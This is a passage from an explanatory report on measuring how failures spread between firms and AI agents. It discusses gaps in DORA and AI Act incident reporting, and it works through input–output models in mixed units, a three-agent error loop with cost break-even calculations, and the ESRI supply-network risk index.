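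None of DORA's criteria measures how often a failure passes from one firm to the next. Suppose a provider sends a corrupted file to 20 banks. Agents at eight of them act on it, and five of those banks have a major incident. The transmission rate is 8 in 20, or 40%, but the supervisor receives only five reports, which contain neither the 8 nor the 20. To calculate the rate, the supervisor would also have to find the three banks with smaller losses and the 12 whose agents ignored or corrected the file, but none of these 15 has to report anything.

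Adding the reported costs across firms can also count the same loss twice. Suppose a bank pays its customers €150,000 for errors that began at a payment processor, and the processor then pays the bank €150,000 for breaking their contract. If DORA covers both firms, each counts a cost of €150,000, because the bank must not subtract the processor's payment. The two figures add up to €300,000, but together the firms have lost only €150,000. DORA also counts lost revenue without subtracting the costs a firm saves during an outage, so it overstates the losses from outages.

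DORA requires the annual EU incident report to cover costs, but the summaries of the first report in Cyprus Mail and in National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA* include no cost figure.

Under the AI Act, a provider must investigate whether its own system caused the harm, but Article 73 doesn't require it to trace a fault through every agent and supplier involved or estimate how much of the harm each one passed on. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could notice when incidents in different countries involve the same model, if the reports identify it. Providers may also group similar incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Grouping would make a shared cause easier to see, but an analyst would still need the number of separate cases in each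 group.

Some incidents that meet the thresholds may also be missing from the data. According to Mondaq, the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets told firms in May 2026 that it had received fewer DORA reports than it expected. The low count could mean that the firms had few major incidents or that they failed to report them.

Outside researchers have even less information, because the EU authorities publish only anonymous, aggregated figures. Supervisors send each other the full reports with names included, so they can much more easily match incidents at different firms to the same provider.

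## Production-network models that calculate in mixed units

Incident reports record what a firm lost, but not how much of its failure reached the next firm. For ordinary goods, economists can estimate how much steel goes into a car and how much electricity goes into the steel, and so how a change in one industry affects the others. These quantities are hard to compare directly because steel is measured in tonnes, electricity in kilowatt-hours and work in hours. The same difficulty arises with AI agents when one agent's wrong record leads to another's faulty report and then to a third's wrong payment.

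### Leontief's model in bushels and dollars

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input–output model, which describes what each industry uses from the others. The encyclopedia article *Input–Output Analysis* explains the model with a small example economy and lists what it produces in a year.

| Product | Agriculture uses | Manufacturing uses | Households use | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
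| Wheat (bushels) | 25 | 20 | 55 | 100 |
| Cloth (yards) | 14 | 6 | 30 | 50 |
| Labour (years) | 80 | 180 | 40 | 300 |

An input coefficient, aᵢⱼ, is the amount of product i that industry j uses for each unit it makes. Manufacturing uses 20 bushels of wheat to make 50 yards of cloth, so its coefficient for wheat is 20/50 = 0.40 bushels per yard. Agriculture's coefficient for cloth is 14/100 = 0.14 yards per bushel. If A is the matrix of coefficients for wheat and cloth, x lists the two outputs and y lists what households use, then

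x = Ax + y

Total output, x, has to cover what the industries use, Ax, and what households use, y, so x = (I − A)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals the sum I + A + A² + A³ + …, in which each term adds one more round of suppliers. If households want one more bushel of wheat, agriculture needs another 0.25 bushels of wheat and 0.14 yards of cloth to grow it. Producing those takes a further 0.12 bushels and 0.05 yards, and the amounts keep shrinking. In total, wheat output rises by 1.46 bushels and cloth output by 0.23 yards.

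In practice, most input–output tables are in money. With wheat at $2 a bushel and cloth at $5 a yard, manufacturing uses $40 of wheat to make $250 of cloth, so its coefficient for wheat changes from 0.40 to 0.16, and agriculture's coefficient for cloth changes from 0.14 to 0.35. The model still gives the same answer: wheat output now rises by $2.91, which is the price of 1.46 bushels. Using money also makes it possible to total each column. Agriculture's 25 bushels, 14 yards and 80 years of labour can't be added in their own units, but together they cost $200.

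### Tonnes and dollars in one table

*Structure of the World Economy*, Leontief's Nobel lecture (1973), includes pollution in his input-output model. In his example, which uses fictitious numbers, the extraction industry uses 0.34 units of other goods and 0.29 units of labour for each unit it produces, makes $0.33 of other payments, and creates 0.09 units of pollution. Leontief wrote that the goods could be measured in pounds, yards or kilowatts, but that some of an industry's payments exist only as money.

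In his own tables, he measured everything in dollars and priced pollution at the average cost of removing it. That price can differ greatly from the dollar value of the harm the pollution does. A company does the same when it values a wrong record at the cost of correcting it.

Leontief's example also has an industry that removes pollution and creates some of its own. The closest equivalent among agents is a checker that corrects some records and damages others. Later agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains did both to claims. An analyst must subtract the damage from the corrections to tell whether the checker helps.

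Other researchers have combined different units in a single calculation. *A Mixed-Unit Input-Output Model for Environmental Life-Cycle Assessment and Material Flow Analysis* (Hawkins, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2007) combines input–output economics with material tracking. The mixed-unit model in *Estimation of Supply Chain Cadmium, Lead, Nickel* covers 500 sectors of the US economy in dollars and four metals (cadmium, lead, nickel and zinc) by mass. A coefficient in such a model can be in kilograms per dollar or dollars per kilogram.

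A table in money and a table in physical units give the same results only if all buyers pay the same price for an industry's product, according to *Physical and Monetary Input-Output Analysis*. If manufacturing pays only $1.50 a bushel for its 20 bushels while everyone else still pays $2, total wheat sales fall from $200 to $190 and the average price falls to $1.90. An analyst who divides manufacturing's $30 of wheat by that average gets 15.8 bushels instead of 20. Average prices can also change with demand. *Hybrid and monetarized input‐output tables* points out that calculations partly or wholly in money may then violate the conservation of mass.

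Converting every wrong record into dollars at a single rate causes the same problem, because a wrong bank account number can cost thousands of dollars while a misspelled street name usually costs nothing. Giving each kind of record its own row in the table is safer, although the records within a row still have to be reasonably alike.

### Losses as a fraction of normal output

Haimes, Santos and their co-authors developed the inoperability input–output model, which measures each industry's loss as a fraction of its normal output. An industry with an inoperability of 0 is working normally, and one with an inoperability of 1 has stopped. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage Macroeconomic Impacts* (2025) applies the model to power cuts with these formulas:

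A* = x̂⁻¹Ax̂

c* = x̂⁻¹Δy

q = (I − A*)⁻¹c*

Here x̂ is a matrix with normal outputs on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Δy is the fall in final demand, and q lists the inoperability of each industry.

If households in the wheat economy buy 10 fewer bushels, or 10% of normal wheat output, the formulas give an inoperability of 14.6% for agriculture and 4.6% for manufacturing. Leontief's original model gives the same percentages, with output falling by 14.6 bushels out of 100 and 2.3 yards out of 50. For this reason, Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, argue that the inoperability model is a straightforward application of the standard one. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) works through the algebra and reaches the same conclusion.

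The model is still convenient for systems whose output has no obvious price. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) applies it to infrastructures, with ageing as the hazard and coefficients that measure how strongly one infrastructure influences another. An AI agent's inoperability could be the share of its normal work that it fails to do.

However, the 14.6% and 4.6% losses can't be added, because they are percentages of different quantities. To calculate a total, the analyst has to return to prices, and the result depends on what those prices measure. The lost output is worth $40.73 ($29.14 of wheat and $11.59 of cloth), but households spent only $20 less. The $40.73 includes wheat and cloth that the industries would have used up themselves. If the analyst counts only wages, at $0.80 a bushel and $3.60 a yard, the total is $20. Adding the lost sales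 of a carmaker and its supplier overstates the loss in the same way.

Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, raises the more serious objection that the model covers only part of the indirect damage from a disaster, tends to overestimate that part, and leaves out most of the indirect gains. When a factory closes, for example, a competitor may gain its customers, just as a second AI provider may gain work when the first one fails. Oosterhaven concludes that the model is unsuitable for deciding which industries to help first.

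The power-cut formulas also trace losses upstream, from the electricity industry to its suppliers, but a factory left without power is downstream. For agents, the analyst would need coefficients that run from the source of a failure to the agents that use its output.

### Changing the units

Leontief's equation can describe failures that spread in this direction. Let xᵢ be the total amount of failure of kind i, and sᵢ the part that comes from outside the network. Let Wᵢⱼ be the amount of kind i that each unit of kind j directly causes. Then

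x = s + Wx

The entries of W are transmission coefficients with units, such as faulty reports per wrong record.

Now suppose the analyst changes the units. Let D be a diagonal matrix whose entry dᵢ is the number of new units in one old unit, for example 100 when dollars become cents. In the new units, the amounts are x′ = Dx and s′ = Ds. Multiplying the equation by D gives

Dx = Ds + DWx

Since D⁻¹D = I, the last term is the same as DWD⁻¹Dx. Therefore

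x′ = s′ + W′x′, where W′ = DWD⁻¹

The new matrix has the same eigenvalues as the old one. If Wv = λv for some vector v, then

W′(Dv) = DWD⁻¹Dv = DWv = λ(Dv)

so λ is an eigenvalue of W′ too. The same argument works in reverse. Failures die out if every eigenvalue is below one in absolute value, a test much like the one for DebtRank, so the answer doesn't depend on the units.

The inoperability formula A* = x̂⁻¹Ax̂ is one of these changes of units. It uses each industry's normal output as the new unit. The wheat economy's eigenvalues are about 0.43 and −0.06 whether the analyst uses bushels and yards, dollars, or fractions of normal output.

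Some simpler tests do depend on the units. In one test from *Input–Output Analysis*, the successive rounds die out if the coefficients in every column add up to less than one. In bushels and yards, the columns add up to 0.39 and 0.52, so the economy passes. If the analyst measures cloth in inches, agriculture needs 5.04 inches of cloth per bushel and the same economy fails. The rounds die out if the economy passes in any set of units, so a failure in one set doesn't show that they continue.

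Measuring each kind of loss doesn't require a common unit either, because x′ = Dx lists the same amounts in different units. Adding the amounts does require one. The wheat economy's outputs add up to 150 if cloth is in yards and 1,900 if it is in inches, and neither total is meaningful. To get a usable total, the analyst has to choose a price pᵢ for each kind of failure and add up pᵢxᵢ.

The derivation covers only changes that multiply a quantity by a constant, so it doesn't cover a score without a true zero, such as Jamshidi and colleagues' hallucination score.

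Each row also has to contain only one kind of failure. Suppose an agent creates 40 wrong records and sends $2,000 in wrong payments, and these lead to 10 complaints. Dividing the complaints by the agent's "total failures" gives 10/2,040 if payments are measured in dollars and 10/200,040 if they are measured in cents. The agent needs one row for records and another for payments, with a separate coefficient for each.

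### Three agents in a loop

Suppose a records agent maintains a company's supplier records. A reporting agent uses them to list what the company owes, and a payment agent pays the amounts listed. The records agent then updates the supplier records from the payments, so a wrong payment can create new wrong records. With invented numbers:

- each wrong record causes 0.2 faulty reports
- each faulty report causes $500 in wrong payments
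- each wrong dollar causes 0.001 new wrong records

A faulty import now leaves 10 wrong records. They cause 2 faulty reports, which cause $1,000 in wrong payments, which create 1 new wrong record. That record causes another 0.2 reports and $100 in wrong payments, and so on. Each trip around the loop produces a tenth as much failure as the one before, because

0.2 × 500 × 0.001 = 0.1

The units cancel when reports per record are multiplied by dollars per report and then by records per dollar, so the product is a plain number. If the analyst counts money in thousands of dollars, the last two coefficients become 0.5 and 1, but the product is still 0.1.

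The total number of wrong records is 10/(1 − 0.1), or about 11.1. They lead to 2.2 faulty reports and $1,111 in wrong payments.

Unlike a loss in the bank clearing model, this loss is not conserved, because the original 10 records stay wrong and cause further errors.

Such a process can keep going only if it contains a loop. If the records agent stopped learning from payments, the failures would end after one pass, even if each faulty report caused $50,000 in wrong payments. If five agents copy a wrong price, and five more copy it from each of them, the second round can produce 25 errors, but the spread ends there if no agent copies the price again.

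Adding loops can raise the totals even if each loop is weak. Suppose the records agent also reads the reports, and each faulty report directly creates 0.5 wrong records. The new loop has a product of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Both loops start and end with the records, so their products add up to 0.2. The totals rise to 12.5 wrong records, 2.5 faulty reports and $1,250.

Suppose the company can afford one improvement to the original system. The reporting agent could check the records it uses, which would halve the number of faulty reports per wrong record. Or the payment agent could question unusual amounts, which would cut the number of wrong payments per faulty report by 80%.

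| | Wrong records | Faulty reports | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 11.1 | 2.22 | $1,111 |
| Check the records | 10.5 | 1.05 | $526 |
| Check the payments | 10.2 | 2.04 | $204 |

Either improvement lowers all three amounts, so the company can tell without prices that each is better than doing nothing. Choosing between them is harder because checking the payments leaves fewer wrong records and less money wrongly paid than the other improvement, but almost twice as many faulty reports.

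Let c be the cost of a faulty report apart from the wrong payments it causes, such as the time staff spend rewriting it. If the wrong records themselves cost nothing, the two improvements are equally good when

526 + 1.05c = 204 + 2.04c

With unrounded figures, this gives a c of about $326. Checking the payments is better if a faulty report costs less than that, and checking the records is better if it costs more.

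The company therefore doesn't need to know the exact cost of a faulty report. If it thinks the cost is between $20 and $150, checking the payments is the better choice throughout that range. If its range is $100 to $1,000, it needs a better estimate. Checking the payments also leaves fewer wrong records, so including their cost would strengthen the case for it. At $100 per wrong record, the break-even cost of a faulty report rises to about $359.

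Recovered money, by contrast, lowers the break-even cost. If the company later gets back half of the wrong payments, but too late to prevent new wrong records, the break-even cost falls to $163. The estimate of $20 to $150 would still settle the choice, but its upper end would be only $13 below break-even.

### When one missing input stops everything

In this example, two wrong records do exactly twice as much damage as one, but losses in production often aren't proportional. A tyre factory that runs out of rubber makes no tyres, however much steel it has, though it can keep running for some time without consultants.

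Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021) include this difference in the Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI), which they present in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*. The index measures the share of an economy's output that would be at risk if one firm failed and no other firm replaced its supply or demand. They reconstructed Hungary's 2017 supply network from value-added tax records covering 91,595 firms. The price of a sale can be calculated from the tax on it, and they used that price as a measure of the amount sold.

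For manufacturers and other physical producers, the main version of the model treats physical inputs as essential and services as non-essential. The scarcest essential input limits what the firm can make. If a factory has half its normal rubber and 80% of its normal steel, it makes half as many tyres as usual. Missing services lower output only in proportion. The model also assumes that suppliers with a small market share are easier to replace.

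A failed firm stops supplying its customers and also stops buying from its own suppliers. Diem and colleagues trace these two effects separately and keep the smaller remaining output for each firm. The index for firm i is then

ESRIᵢ = Σⱼ (sⱼ / S) × (1 − hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the fraction of its normal output that firm j can still produce, sⱼ is firm j's normal sales within the network, and S is the sum of those sales over all firms.

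As in DebtRank, the calculation works mainly with fractions and uses money to weight them at the end. The rule for essential inputs needs no prices because it compares each input with its own normal amount. For non-essential inputs, prices enter earlier because the model adds these inputs together, which requires a common unit for things like an hour of consulting and a month of cleaning.

Diem and colleagues found 32 firms, 0.035% of the total, that would each put about 23% of output at risk by failing alone. Only 165 firms had an index above 1%. The output at risk overlaps between firms, so adding the percentages would count some of it more than once. For the 32 firms, the sum would be more than seven times the network's output.

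The 32 firms differ in size by up to four orders of magnitude. About two-thirds of them depend on each other so heavily that if one fails, the others do too. The rest supply this core directly or indirectly, and some of them are small. One of these small suppliers would become much less risky if its customer found a second supplier. An agent that maintains one short file could be just as important if every payment depended on it.

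The size of this group depends heavily on which inputs the model treats as essential. When Diem and colleagues made every input essential, they found 66 firms with an index of about 42%. The group disappeared when they made every input non-essential, which made the model linear. They had no data on which inputs each firm could do without, so they assigned the rules by industry and acknowledge that this may cause errors.

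A linear model of agents could miss a critical dependency in the same way. A payment agent that cannot log in to the bank does nothing, even if all its other inputs are available. The rule for essential inputs is probably the better starting point for halted work. It could also suit some wrong outputs, since a payment sent to the wrong account is no more misdirected if the address on the invoice was wrong too. Changing units would still make no difference under this rule, but a fixed coefficient for each link would no longer describe the network.

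Diem and colleagues also tested whether industry-level data would be enough. They simulated three shocks that each reduced activity in electronic-components manufacturing by 18%. One hit every firm equally, one closed firm A, and one reduced firm B's activity by 59%. The shocks to A and B each damaged other industries differently from the uniform shock, and their deviations from it were negatively correlated. An average coefficient for "the payment agents" could hide similar differences between individual agents.

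A list of critical firms also goes out of date. Of the 32 firms in the riskiest group in 2016, only 20 were still in it a year later. Diem and colleagues suggest that firms may have added or dropped suppliers, or lost market share.

*ESRIcascade.jl* (2026), which presents faster software for the calculation, reports that researchers have since found similar small cores in other countries. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data to estimate the resilience of a national economy* (2021) found 65 high-risk firms in a network inferred from phone data. Its estimates were fairly certain for the firms with the highest and lowest risk, but not for those in between, whose risk could depend on the direction of one or a few links. If the same is true of agents, a company with an incomplete map of its dependencies might still find the most critical ones.

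### Where fixed coefficients mislead

A linear model sets no upper limit on the number of wrong records. Suppose each faulty report in the three-agent loop causes $6,000 in wrong payments instead of $500. The loop's product is then 1.2, so each trip around the loop adds 20% more wrong records than the one before, and the total grows forever. Solving the equation still gives an answer, 10/(1 − 1.2), or −50 wrong records. An analyst should therefore check the eigenvalues before using software to solve the equation.

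In reality, limited money and records can slow or stop the spread of errors. If the payment agent can send only $2,000 before its account is empty, the wrong payments create 2 new wrong records and the process stops at 12 wrong records and 2.4 faulty reports. The company may also have only a few hundred supplier records, so an update can hit one that is already wrong, which a linear model would count twice. This saturation matters much more when 11 of 20 records are wrong than when 11 of 10,000 are, where its effect is small.

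The coefficients are also averages, and they can change during the incident. For example, staff may miss the first wrong payment but switch off the payment agent after the tenth. A company that fits its coefficients in small fault-injection tests, as Yu and colleagues did, may learn little about a large failure.

*Input–Output Analysis* states that small errors in the coefficients cause only small changes in the results. This is true of the three-agent loop, where making the product 2% larger raises the total by about 0.2%. But if the product were 0.9, the same 2% error would raise the total by 22%. The estimates are least reliable for networks closest to the point where the total grows without limit.

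The equation x = s + Wx gives only the final amounts, not how long they take to build up. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) writes the inoperability model as a series of steps, in which each system's state depends on the state of the others one step earlier. In the three-agent loop, 90% of the wrong payments happen on the first trip. If the product of the entries of W around the loop were 0.9, reaching 90% would take 22 trips. If the records agent updated its files once a month, staff would then have nearly two years to intervene, and the wrong payments would probably never reach the full total.

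Even if the model predicts every amount correctly, an analyst can still mistake intermediate errors for realized losses. In the example, only the $1,111 in wrong payments has left the network. Suppose the analyst also values each intermediate error by the wrong payments it causes. A faulty report is then valued at $500, and a wrong record at $100 because it causes a fifth of a faulty report. At those values, the 2.2 reports come to $1,111 and the 11.1 records to another $1,111. Adding both to the payments gives $3,333, three times what the company paid out by mistake.
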